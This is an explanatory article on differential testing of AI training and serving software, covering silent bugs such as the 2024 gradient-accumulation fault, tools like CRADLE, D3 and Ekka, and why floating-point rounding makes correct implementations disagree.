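# Differential Testing of AI Training Software: Finding Silent Bugs When Correct Runs Disagree

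## What is a silent training bug, and why compare implementations to find one?

Differential testing is a method for finding faults in software. A tester gives the same input to two or more programs that should do the same job, then investigates any difference in their outputs. Engineers have used it for decades on compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into instructions for a processor.

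The method also applies to the software that trains large AI models. A bug in that software may not stop a training run or print an error message. After months of computing on expensive chips, it can produce a model that works, but worse than it should or differently from what its developers intended. Comparing the software with a second version is an obvious way to look for such bugs. But two correct versions also disagree slightly, because computers round their results and add long lists of numbers in varying orders, so a tester has to distinguish these harmless differences from those caused by a bug.

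### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the software runs a batch of example texts through the model to get its predictions. A loss function then reduces those predictions to a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall as each weight changes. Finally, the optimizer moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, a setting engineers choose in advance.

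Hugging Face's *Performing gradient accumulation with Accelerate*, a tutorial for an open-source training library, contains an example small enough to check by hand. The model predicts *wx* from an input *x*, and its only weight, *w*, starts at 0. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 8 and each target is twice its input, so the ideal weight is 2. The loss is the average squared error, so the gradient at *w* = 0 is the average of −4*x*², or −102. With a learning rate of 0.02, the optimizer moves the weight from 0 to 0.02 × 102 = 2.04.

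### The training stack

Many layers separate a step like that from a real run. The training stack is all the software and hardware that turns data and a model definition into trained weights. Researchers write the top layer, a script that selects the data, defines the model and sets the learning rate. The script calls a general framework such as PyTorch, which derives the backward pass automatically. Below the framework, small programs called kernels each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator chip. Communication libraries move numbers between chips. The chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), are the bottom layer.

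Large models need one more layer of software because they do not fit on a single chip. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks for Large Language Models* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studies three frameworks that provide it: DeepSpeed from Microsoft, Megatron-LM from NVIDIA and Colossal-AI from HPC-AI Tech. These frameworks divide the work in several ways, often at once. In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples, and the chips combine their gradients before each update. Model parallelism splits the model, for instance by giving each chip one part of a large matrix. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive stages of the model to successive chips and passes small batches down the line. ZeRO removes the duplicates that data parallelism creates, first of the optimizer's records, then of the gradients,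 then of the weights. Other techniques save memory by storing numbers in less precise formats, or by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them.

A single training run can mix several codebases. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, used Megatron-LM for its model code, tensor parallelism and data loading, and DeepSpeed for its ZeRO optimizer and pipelining. Training took three and a half months on 384 GPUs.

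However engineers divide the work, the specification stays close to that of the toy example. Apart from rounding, the update should match what a single, sufficiently large chip would compute with the plain step. Engineers can therefore compare most of these techniques with the plain version of the same calculation, at least on a model small enough to run both ways.

### Silent bugs and the missing oracle

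A silent bug makes training compute something other than what its developers intended, without a crash or an error message. Yu and colleagues collected cases that show how ordinary these faults can be. In Colossal-AI, a data loader failed to move through its batches, so it kept feeding the program the same prompts. In DeepSpeed, the code updated the learning-rate schedule after the optimizer's step, so the optimizer kept using a default value. Neither fault breaks a rule of the programming language, so the arithmetic still runs, but on the wrong data or with the wrong step size.

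Loud failures are easier to identify as bugs. McKeeman (1998) wrote in *Differential Testing for Software* that "A crash is never the right answer", so a tester can call a crash a bug without knowing the correct output. To judge any other result, the tester needs an oracle, which is a way to determine the correct output. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input.

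This problem is severe in training. A reader can tell that 2.04 is a sensible result in the toy example because the answer is 2, but nobody knows in advance what the billions of weights in a language model should be.

Engineers watch the loss, but a falling loss is weak evidence that the code is right. Following a somewhat wrong gradient usually still lowers the loss, and the optimizer keeps correcting for earlier errors as it goes. A faulty run can therefore produce a smooth curve that ends a little higher than it should, and an engineer can't recognise the difference without the correct program's curve, which isn't available. Some faults also take a long time to affect the loss (one known bug took 4,000 steps to show). If the fault is in the loss calculation itself, the reported loss is wrong too.

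### Letting programs check each other

McKeeman faced a similar oracle problem while working on compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation. A random generator could write millions of C test programs, but no one could work out by hand what each should print. McKeeman and colleagues compiled each program with several C compilers, ran the results and compared them. If one compiler's version behaved differently from the others, they had a possible bug. The method uses machine time in place of human effort, and McKeeman likened it to particle physics, where researchers search through millions of dull events for a few interesting ones.

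Much of the work went into the test inputs. A random string of characters rarely gets past the first stage of a compiler, so the group built generators at seven levels of quality, from raw characters up to complete, valid programs that print all their variables at the end. A second program then shortened each failing test by removing statements and simplifying constants for as long as the failure persisted. It typically cut 500 or 600 lines down to a handful, often after 10,000 or more compilations. The bugs included a compiler that evaluated the constant 1.1 as false and another that gave a wrong answer for *x*/*x*. Most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers, not Digital's own, so a tester cannot assume that the other program in a comparison is correct.

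The best-known success is Csmith, a generator of random C programs that Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah presented in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Each program finishes by printing a checksum, a single number that summarises the final values of its variables. If the same program prints different checksums when built with two compilers, at least one of them has mistranslated it. Over three years the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in mature compilers that had large test suites of their own. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One widely distributed version of the GCC compiler mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. The group also found silent errors in CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness,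 in the parts that the proof did not cover.

If a specification allows exactly one output for each input, and each program always gives the same output for the same input, then two programs that disagree cannot both be right. The disagreement does not show which one is wrong. With three or more programs, the tester can take a majority vote, which Yang and colleagues call a heuristic, since the majority can be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two programs will also agree when they share an error or when the input triggers neither program's errors. A long series of agreements is therefore evidence only against mistakes the programs are unlikely to share, and only for the kinds of input that have been tested.

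Both assumptions take work to satisfy even for compilers. The C standard leaves some behaviour open, so two correct compilers may differ. Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour so that each test program had a single meaning. The harder obstacle for training software is floating-point arithmetic, which makes up almost all of training and in which rounding lets correct programs differ. McKeeman regarded such differences as uninteresting and had the test programs print only a few significant digits. The 2011 version of Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers at all. Compiler testers have found silent bugs by comparison in software that experts believed was sound, but they did so where correct programs could reasonably be expected to match exactly.

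### The gradient-accumulation bug

A fault that became public in October 2024 shows how the method works on training software and how it can fail. Gradient accumulation makes it possible to train with batches too large for a chip's memory. The software splits the batch into micro-batches, runs the forward and backward passes on each in turn, adds up the gradients, and then has the optimizer take one step. The *Gradient accumulation* page of Hugging Face's Transformers documentation gives the example of four micro-batches of 8 texts each, which should produce the same update as one batch of 32.

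Suppose one micro-batch holds a single token with loss 4, and another holds three tokens with loss 1 each. The intended loss is the average over all four tokens, (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.75. The faulty code averaged within each micro-batch first, giving 4 and 1, and then averaged those to get 2.5. The lone token therefore counted for half of the total and each of the others for a sixth, when all four should have counted for a quarter. The gradient is weighted the same way, so the update leans towards the lone token. This alters the direction of the step as well as its length, so changing the learning rate would not correct it.

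In general, let micro-batch *g* hold *m*_g tokens with average loss *l*_g. The correct loss weights each *l*_g by *m*_g; the faulty loss weights them all equally. A little algebra gives the gap:

faulty loss − correct loss = −cov(*m*, *l*) / mean(*m*)

Here cov is the covariance, which is negative when micro-batches with fewer tokens have higher losses. In the example, the covariance is −1.5 and the mean number of tokens is 2, so the gap is 0.75, as expected. If all micro-batches have the same number of tokens, the gap is zero and the faulty code gives the correct result. If the longer micro-batches have higher losses, the result is too low. For example, with a loss of 1 on the lone token and 4 on each of the others, the code reports 2.5, but the true mean is 3.25.

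Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, a post from Unsloth, a maker of fine-tuning software, told how the fault came to light. A developer whom they name as Zhaofeng had found it in 2021, without lasting effect. In October 2024 Benjamin Marie found it again by noticing that training with accumulation gave a higher loss than training on the full batch. Daniel and Michael repeated the comparison with an effective batch of 16, split in five different ways, and the loss was higher whenever the software used more accumulation steps. (They also offer a proof that the faulty loss is always the higher one in a simple case. The proof takes for granted that each micro-batch has the same total loss whatever its length, and the reversed example above shows that the result can go the other way.)

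Daniel and Michael traced the discrepancy to the division in the loss. When they removed the denominator, all the curves fell on top of each other. A popular theory had been that rounding was the cause, because adding up many gradients accumulates many small errors, but researchers saw the same discrepancy when they did the additions in a more precise number format. Daniel and Michael also measured how far the final weights of a small add-on model were from those that full-batch training produced. They attributed a distance of 0.0068 to rounding and found distances of 0.0196 to 0.0286 under the faulty code, rising with the number of accumulation steps. The bug's effect was only about three to four times the size of the harmless rounding difference, so it was reasonable to suspect rounding first.

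Unsloth's own trainer and Hugging Face's both had the bug, and Hugging Face released a fix within days. In a follow-up on Reddit, danielhanchen (2024) wrote that most trainers had calculated the quantity incorrectly because of a common misconception that accumulation was exactly equivalent to a full batch. Runs on several chips could have the same problem, because each chip may hold a different number of tokens. Unsloth's claim that the bug harmed everyone's training, including pretraining, goes too far. By the formula above, the bug has no effect when every micro-batch contains the same number of tokens, and developers who pack their texts into fixed-length blocks are close to that case.

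Two of the affected trainers, compared on the same accumulation settings, would have agreed because they shared the mistake. The comparison that exposed the bug set one trainer against itself, using the full batch as the reference implementation, the version trusted as the standard. The choice of input mattered just as much. Hugging Face's toy example is a small differential test that trains the one-weight model once on all eight numbers and once in four groups of two, and gets 2.04 both times. Because the groups are equal in size, the test passes with the same averaging rule that fails on real text. Hugging Face (2022), in an edition of the same tutorial extended after the bug became known, adds a test on sequences of 1 to 16 tokens. It divides by the total of 136 tokens across two chips, and the weights with and without accumulation match to every printed digit.

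The specification also has to be clear before anyone can call a result wrong. For example, Fireworks AI, which offers model training as a service, averages the loss over tokens in ordinary fine-tuning. When it trains a model on human preferences, it averages over pairs of answers instead, so that each pair counts equally regardless of length. Two programs that follow different conventions will produce different results even if neither has a bug.

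Related faults have kept appearing. In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of a later Transformers version, 4.46.1, reported a loss that was much too large when accumulation was on. In August 2026, DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* fixed a case where a loss depended on two forward passes but the software scaled the gradient from only one of them. The symptoms can be slight. In another thread, *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user split a batch of 64 in two ways and got first-step losses of 4.0953 and 4.0978, a gap of 0.06%. A wrong denominator, rounding or some random element in the model could cause that gap, and the two losses alone aren't enough to tell which.

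### A flipped sign

The accumulation bug made models somewhat worse. An accident at OpenAI made one do the opposite of what its developers wanted. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training versions of the language model GPT-2 to continue texts in a style that people liked, for example with positive sentiment. Human labelers chose the best of four continuations, a second model learned from those choices to give any continuation a score, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to earn high scores. To keep the text natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The full reward for a continuation *y* of a text *x* was

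R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where *r* is the learned score, π and ρ are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model give to *y*, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A refactor, which is a rewrite that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. They do not write out the algebra, but their account makes sense if the first flip reversed the whole of R, which would have rewarded drift into gibberish, and the second restored the penalty. The program would then have maximised −*r* while still keeping the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, even when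 the opening was innocent. The researchers called the result "maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

The run succeeded as optimization. The text was fluent, and the quantity that the code maximized presumably rose as it should, so checking either one would not have revealed the fault. The fault had changed the model's behaviour without reducing its competence. Faults in this part of the stack, like the accidental exposure of a model's reasoning text to its graders, are therefore a matter of safety as well as quality.

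The bug would also have been among the easiest to catch by comparison. A refactor leaves the developer with two implementations of one specification, the old code and the new. McKeeman had recommended differential testing for the similar case of a new compiler that must reproduce the behaviour of the one it replaces. Had someone passed a single continuation through both versions of the reward code, the learned score would have entered with opposite signs, which rounding could not explain. Ziegler and colleagues instead suggested letting any labeler halt a training run, much as Toyota workers can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

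### How common such faults are

The best available count comes from Yu and colleagues, who examined 308 resolved bugs in the three distributed frameworks: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and 9 in Megatron-LM. They used reports that the developers had labelled as bugs and closed with a code change. Two researchers independently classified the bugs by symptom and cause. Their agreement was poor at first (a kappa score of 0.5, where 1 is perfect) but rose above 0.9 after they discussed the criteria with a third researcher. They identified six symptoms.

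| Symptom | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The program starts, then stops unexpectedly | A tensor operation in Megatron-LM fails under pipeline parallelism |
| Incorrect functionality | The program runs normally but gives wrong output | DeepSpeed gives varying results for identical inputs and a fixed random seed |
| Build failure | The program does not compile or install | DeepSpeed does not install on Apple M2 chips |
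| Poor performance | The result is right but takes too much time or memory | An optimizer in DeepSpeed runs more than four times slower on some processors |
| Release error | Users cannot get the newest version | Colossal-AI's release process skips a step |
| Hang | The program stalls without a message | Colossal-AI waits forever while several machines try to connect |

The three most common symptoms were crashes, build failures and "incorrect functionality", the category nearest to a silent bug. Incorrect functionality turned up more than twice as often in training as in inference, the later use of a finished model. The most frequent causes were misuse of programming interfaces, wrong configuration, incorrect implementation and missing checks on preconditions. Four more came from distribution itself: errors in placing data on devices, communicating between machines, handling tensors spread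 over several chips, and timing parallel processes. Almost every cause could produce any of the four most common symptoms, so an engineer who sees a wrong output has little hint of where to look.

In 48% of the repairs, developers changed ten lines or fewer. Finding those lines was sometimes hard because some bugs appear only at scale. One user encountered such a bug while training a large model on eight high-end GPUs with 1,024 gigabytes of main memory, and a second user with more modest hardware could not reproduce it. A differential test on a small model would not have revealed it either.

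These figures do not measure the rate of silent bugs in frontier training, the training of the most capable models. The category includes inference faults as well as training faults, only nine cases come from Megatron-LM, and the sample excludes the leading laboratories' private training stacks. More fundamentally, a bug could enter the study only after somebody had noticed it, reported it and merged a fix. Crashes and failed installations are much easier to notice than silent bugs. Three years passed between the first discovery of the accumulation fault and its general correction, and there is no count of faults that nobody has noticed yet.

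## What has comparing deep-learning software found so far?

The first systematic comparisons of deep-learning software used only models that had already been trained, which are easier to compare because their weights no longer change. Researchers have since compared single library functions, single training steps and the software that runs models for users.

### One model on several backends

Keras, a library for building neural networks, let users write a model once and run it on any of three lower-level libraries, called backends: Google's TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK, or Theano. *CRADLE* (Pham, Lutellier and colleagues, 2019) used this feature to compare the backends, giving each one the same model with the same weights and inputs. The comparison covered 30 existing models, most of them image classifiers, on 15 versions of Keras.

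Theano and CNTK always produced slightly different raw outputs, by amounts from 10⁻⁵ down to less than 10⁻¹⁰, so comparing these directly was no use as a test. CRADLE instead checked whether the difference changed the answer. For a classifier, it gave a backend 16 points for ranking the correct label first, 8, 4, 2 or 1 for ranking it second to fifth, and 0 otherwise. It counted a gap of at least 8 points between two backends as a disagreement, which happens when only one ranks the correct label first, or when one ranks it second and the other leaves it out of the top five.

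Some models output a number instead, such as a steering angle. For these models, CRADLE divided the difference between the sizes of the two backends' errors by their sum, and used a threshold of 0.2. If the true angle is 0 and the backends give 0.4 and −0.1, the result is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. This measure can miss disagreements, because answers of 0.1 and −0.1 would score zero although they steer the car in opposite directions.

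The comparison produced 361 disagreements in 28 of the 30 models. Pham and colleagues traced them to seven silent bugs and found five more that caused crashes. Developers had fixed nine of the 12 by publication. Only three were new, and developers had confirmed two of those.

One of the silent bugs was in batch normalization, an operation that rescales numbers by dividing them by their standard deviation. The correct formula adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, which prevents division by zero. CNTK took the square root first and then added ε. If ε is 0.001, the correct and faulty divisors are almost the same when the variance is 1 (1.0005 and 1.001), but when the variance is 0 they are 0.032 and 0.001, which makes the faulty result about thirty times too large. In one image model, the bug produced disagreements on 580 of 5,000 photographs, including one of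 a petri dish that CNTK labelled an analog clock.

An accuracy score could miss this bug. On both TensorFlow and CNTK, a dog-species classifier's first guess was right 29.9% of the time and its top five guesses included the correct label 64.4% of the time, even though the two backends disagreed on individual pictures. A correct label also doesn't show which program is faulty. In another case, a faulty TensorFlow backend recognised a picture of bananas, while CNTK, working correctly, labelled it a tennis ball. The model itself was wrong about the picture, and the bug happened to hide the mistake.

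CRADLE also looked for the source of each disagreement, by comparing the backends' intermediate results layer by layer. If *d* is the average difference after a layer and *d*₀ the largest difference going into it, the layer's score is

(*d* − *d*₀) / (*d*₀ + 10⁻⁷)

A high score means that the difference grew sharply in that layer, so the layer is a suspect. For four of the seven silent bugs, the first suspect was the function that developers later repaired. This greatly narrows the search, because a single run can call 781 backend functions. Pham and colleagues reported no false alarms, but they had chosen the thresholds to avoid false alarms on this collection of models. They tested the thresholds by holding back a fifth of the models at a time, which does not show that the thresholds would suit a language model.

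### Generated models and single functions

Existing models use only a small share of what a library can do. *Audee* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2020) therefore searched combinations of model structures, parameters, weights and inputs to find ones that expose logic bugs, crashes or "not a number" results, which a computer returns when a calculation has no valid answer. Muffin also generates models, either as chains of layers with random shortcuts or as sequences of small interconnected cells.

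Other tools test individual functions and need only one library. *D3* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes several of them. FreeFuzz compares a function's results on a CPU and a GPU. DeepREL automatically finds pairs of functions in a library that should give the same result. EAGLE uses 16 handwritten rules. One rule is that a function's version for sparse data (mostly zeros) should agree with its version for ordinary data.

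Staying within one library was more practical because Keras 2 dropped support for several backends, and programs that convert models between libraries handle only some kinds of layer. (Keras 3 supports three backends again.) DLLens again compares two libraries, using a language model to build the equivalent computations, so a mistake in the generated code could look like a bug in a library.

Disagreements between single functions are easy to trace, but many faults appear only when layers are combined. Wang and colleagues estimated that function-level tools would have missed 17 of the 21 bugs their own tool found, because those bugs require a model with several layers. They reached that figure by reasoning about each bug, without running the other tools.

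### One training step on different numbers of processors

D3, a tool that Wang and colleagues built, extended the comparison to training. It requires training on several processors to match training on one, within a threshold, so the tester needs no second library.

D3 generates a model and random data, trains the model for one step under each setting, then runs every resulting model on the same input. The settings vary the number of processors from one to eight, the way the software splits the model, the type of processor, and the precision of the weights and of the intermediate values. They also vary the component that does the splitting. Wang and colleagues tested 77 combinations in PyTorch and 24 in TensorFlow, with 400 models and 4,000 inputs for each library. Two outputs *a* and *b* agree if every pair of elements satisfies

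|*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |*b*|

The formula comes from the libraries' own test suites. For an output of 0.5, it allows a difference of 0.00055.

D3 found 16,073 disagreements and 21 bugs, 14 of them silent. The most instructive bug affected a multinational company's production models. The software summed the gradients from different processors instead of averaging them, so using two processors doubled the gradient. The company first trained its models on, for example, 128 GPUs and later updated them on 64, which halved the gradient even though nobody had changed the learning rate. The bug reduced the models' accuracy and the company's revenue, but the loss of accuracy was small until training had run for a long time. It appeared only when the software split the model itself across processors, because ordinary data parallelism averaged the gradients.

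Other silent bugs depended on different combinations of settings:

| Fault | Settings that expose it | Disagreements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch normalizes each processor's part of the batch separately | Number of processors | 1,132 | Fixed |
| TensorFlow fails to share the range of intermediate values between processors when it stores them in fewer bits | Number of processors, weight precision | 3,947 | Confirmed |
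| A TensorFlow layer that should stay frozen keeps learning | Number of processors, weight precision | 116 | Reported |
| PyTorch returns "not a number" with 8-bit intermediate values | Number of processors, precision of weights and intermediate values | 5,304 | Reported |

Whether the problem in the first row counts as a bug depends on the specification. PyTorch's developers addressed it by adding a second, synchronized version of the operation, but the original still gives different results on different numbers of processors. D3 counts this as a bug because its rule requires equivalent results.

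Of the 21 bugs, nine were already known and 12 were new. Developers had confirmed or fixed all nine known bugs and five of the new ones, but had not yet replied about the other seven. Wang and colleagues state that all 16,073 disagreements indicate true bugs. About 44% of the disagreements belong to five silent bugs that were still awaiting a reply. Most of those disagreements are "not a number" results, which rounding is unlikely to explain, so the claim is plausible for them. For the rest of the 44%, the claim depends on the researchers' own judgement.

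Eleven of the 21 bugs need at least one training step to appear, so tests of finished models would miss them. Wang and colleagues stopped after one step to limit nondeterminism. Many of the models they generated were based on recommendation systems, which predict what a user will click, and none ran on more than eight processors.

### Tracing faults in serving software

Serving software runs a finished model for users. It does only the forward pass, but it must be so fast that its developers rewrite much of the model's code. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from bug reports for two popular open-source serving frameworks, vLLM and SGLang. In about half of the 70 resolved cases, developers had compared the framework with another one by hand. About 19% of the causes were purely numerical, such as rounding errors that built up in a long sum, with no mistake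 in the program's logic.

One of these errors affected Google's Gemma 3 model. In five of every six layers, the model uses a sliding window that limits each token to drawing on nearby text, but vLLM applied the window to every layer. Gu and colleagues report that accuracy on a benchmark of everyday reasoning fell by nearly 30% without any warning, and that developers took three months to find the cause. Given a word problem about a sandwich order, the reference software correctly answered $29, while vLLM answered $100.

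Ekka automates the search for such a cause. It takes the faulty framework and a trusted one, usually Hugging Face's Transformers, and records the output of every component in both while they process the same prompt. It then works in three stages:

1. A language model matches the components. This takes more than comparing names, because vLLM may do in one component what Transformers does in three.
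2. The language model writes short programs that put the matched outputs into the same form, for example by joining three tables of numbers into one.
3. Ekka measures how far each pair of outputs differs and looks for the first component after which the difference stays high.

In the third stage, Ekka has to separate errors from rounding. It also runs the trusted framework in a more precise number format and uses that result as a standard. Its error ratio is

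R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

where X_T is the output of the framework under test, X_R is the trusted framework's output in the same low precision, Y_R is its output in high precision, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The double bars mean the overall size of a difference. If rounding alone moves the trusted output by 0.010 and the tested output is off by 0.011, the ratio is about 1.1, so the tested framework is hardly less accurate than the trusted one. Gu and colleagues adapted the idea from TTrace, a checker for distributed training.

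Ekka uses a threshold of 1.5. In correct components, 99% of the ratios were below 1.41, while the faulty components in nine reproduced bugs had ratios from 3.13 to 1,094. The Gemma 3 fault had a ratio of 17. A single high ratio may only mean that the language model aligned the outputs badly, so Ekka looks for a lasting rise.

In 80% of first attempts on 17 real bugs, Ekka named three components that included the faulty one, at an average cost of about $30 a case. On nine of these bugs, Ekka's rate was 84%, compared with 60% and 48% for two general coding agents that had the same language model and the original bug report. Gu and colleagues left out bugs that needed unavailable hardware, very large models or unusual timing, so these rates apply to faults that an engineer can reproduce on modest equipment.

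Ekka also diagnosed four new errors, all of which developers confirmed. Ekka started from open bug reports, so users had already noticed that something was wrong, but nobody had explained the errors. One of the four is also among the 17 test cases. Ekka is therefore good evidence that comparison can locate a known fault with little effort, but weaker evidence that it can discover one. Ekka also needs a correct reference, and even Hugging Face's own trainer had contained the gradient-accumulation bug.

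### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs, so in effect it maintains three implementations of one service. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) described three faults that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. Kellogg (2025) explained in *Anthropic full postmortem* that these servers were meant for very long texts and that an affected session kept returning to them. InfoQ (2025) reported that the fault affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second fault was a wrong setting on TPU servers that put odd characters or broken code into some answers.

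The third fault involved a hidden bug in XLA, the compiler that translates models into instructions for TPUs. Anthropic triggered the bug on 25 August when it deployed new code for choosing each token of an answer. The code used an approximate version of top-k, an operation that picks out the most probable candidates. Kellogg summarised the problem as a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Such a mismatch can change which candidate comes first. For example, scores of 10.01 and 10.02 differ in a 32-bit format, but both become 10 in the 16-bit format common in AI.

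Anthropic withdrew the change from its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September. User complaints then pointed to Opus 3, and on 12 September the company added that model to the affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as well. Anthropic also replaced the approximate top-k with an exact one that uses higher precision.

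Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The three faults overlapped, and each caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints "didn't point to any single cause", in Anthropic's words, quoted by InfoQ. The company added a test for unexpected characters to its release process only after the second fault. A fault like the third may also barely change a benchmark score, since one badly chosen token doesn't necessarily spoil an answer.

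Comparing finished answers from two kinds of chip would not have settled the matter either, because Claude normally chooses tokens partly at random, so two correct servers can produce different answers to the same question. A useful test would have to compare the candidate tokens and their probabilities before the random choice. Anthropic had three implementations it could have compared this way, but having them was not enough to reveal the bug.

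### Beyond the first step

Almost all of these comparisons cover a single function, a forward pass or a model already deployed. D3 goes furthest into training, but it stops after one step. That is enough to catch a gradient of the wrong size, but not a fault that begins later. The data loader in Colossal-AI that kept returning the same prompts would pass such a test, because the faulty and correct programs would train on the same first batch and differ only from the second step onwards.

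A long run also saves and reloads checkpoints, changes its learning rate and carries optimizer state from one step to the next. Any of these can go wrong after a correct start. More recent work goes further into training. TTrace checks intermediate values in distributed training, OpGuard checks for bitwise matches between runs, and another study compares two separately written fine-tuning stacks. None of the tools described above has followed two implementations through a training run as long as a frontier model needs.

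## Why do two correct implementations give different numbers?

The specification of a training step fixes which numbers to add, but usually not their order. The order wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every addition, so two programs can both follow the specification and still produce different results.

### Rounding

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets its scale, as in scientific notation. The bfloat16 format, which is common in AI training, keeps eight significant bits (binary digits). It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512. The sum 256 + 1 therefore falls halfway between two representable numbers, 256 and 258. The usual rule rounds such ties to the number whose last significant bit is 0, which here is 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because each 1 is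 rounded away, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. This means floating-point addition is not associative, so the way the terms are grouped can change the result.

Machine epsilon measures how coarse a format is by the gap between 1 and the next larger number. For a format with *p* significant bits, this gap is 2^(1−*p*). Rounding to the nearest number causes a relative error of at most half of machine epsilon. Han (2026), in *Mojo*, gives the values for float32 and float64, and the others follow from the formula.

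| Format | Significant bits | Machine epsilon | Gap just above 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵² ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| float32 | 24 | 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00003 |
| float16, and NVIDIA's TF32 | 11 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 0.25 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.008 | 2 |
| 8-bit (E4M3 version) | 4 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 32 |

Most kernels reduce the problem by multiplying bfloat16 numbers but keeping the running total in float32, then rounding to bfloat16 once at the end. Changing the order of the additions then affects only the last digits of the total, and the final rounding usually removes the difference. Occasionally the rounding enlarges it instead, as when totals of 256.9999 and 257.0001 become 256 and 258.

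A long sum can be added in many orders. The Thinking Machines Lab essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. The specification gives no reason to prefer one order over another.

### Atomic additions

A GPU has many cores working at once. If a hundred cores each hold one number, a simple way to add them up is atomic addition. The hardware guarantees that every number enters the total, but not in what order. The order depends on which core finishes first, so the result can vary between runs on the same machine.

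In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured this on three generations of NVIDIA GPU (the A100, L40S and H100). They split each long sum in a matrix multiplication into pieces and combined the pieces atomically. In 15 of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU, 50 runs gave 50 different results. The spread was at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the output's size, about twice the machine epsilon of float32. When they added the pieces in a fixed order instead, every run gave the same result, and the median time was 4% shorter.

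Developers have removed atomic additions from most common kernels, and a language model's forward pass usually contains none. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

The backward pass is less reproducible than the forward pass. It has to differentiate attention, the operation through which each token draws on other tokens in the text. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists three fast versions of attention, all deterministic in the forward pass but nondeterministic by default in the backward pass. Training can therefore vary from run to run even where the same model's forward pass would not.

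### Automatic kernel selection

Libraries contain many kernels for the same operation, and which is fastest depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Some software therefore autotunes: it times several candidates on the spot and keeps the fastest. OpenXLA, the project behind the XLA compiler, warns that heat, changing clock speeds and the operating system's scheduling can disturb these timings. Restarting the program on the same machine may then select a different kernel with a different reduction order. When Cooper and colleagues repeated one search three times on an A100, the selected kernel changed for one of nine matrix shapes. The same kernel was fastest on all of the three GPUs tested for only three of the nine shapes.

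Different kernels can produce identical numbers. In the small-batch searches, 72 candidate kernels produced only four distinct outputs, because most of their settings changed how the work was scheduled but not the order in which numbers were added.

Tests can easily miss this source of variation. When PyTorch autotunes convolutions, an operation common in image models, it keeps the kernel it selects until the program ends. Only restarting the program could reveal the variation, because repeating the operation within one run would use the same kernel each time.

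Other libraries select kernels by a fixed rule, so the choice varies only between machines or software versions. One such rule depends on the chip's number of cores. For the same multiplication, it split each sum into 2 pieces on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100. According to the guarantee a user quotes in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, gives the same bits on every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores. The guarantee does not apply across versions of the library.

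### Sums across chips

In data parallelism, the chips add up their gradients before each update, and the order of addition depends on the route the numbers take. Suppose three chips hold gradients of 256, 1 and 1 for the same weight and add them in bfloat16. If the sum starts with the 256, the result is 256, but if it starts with the two ones, the result is 258. Communication libraries use several kinds of route, including rings, where each chip adds its number and passes the total to the next one, and trees, where pairs of chips combine their numbers, then pairs of pairs.

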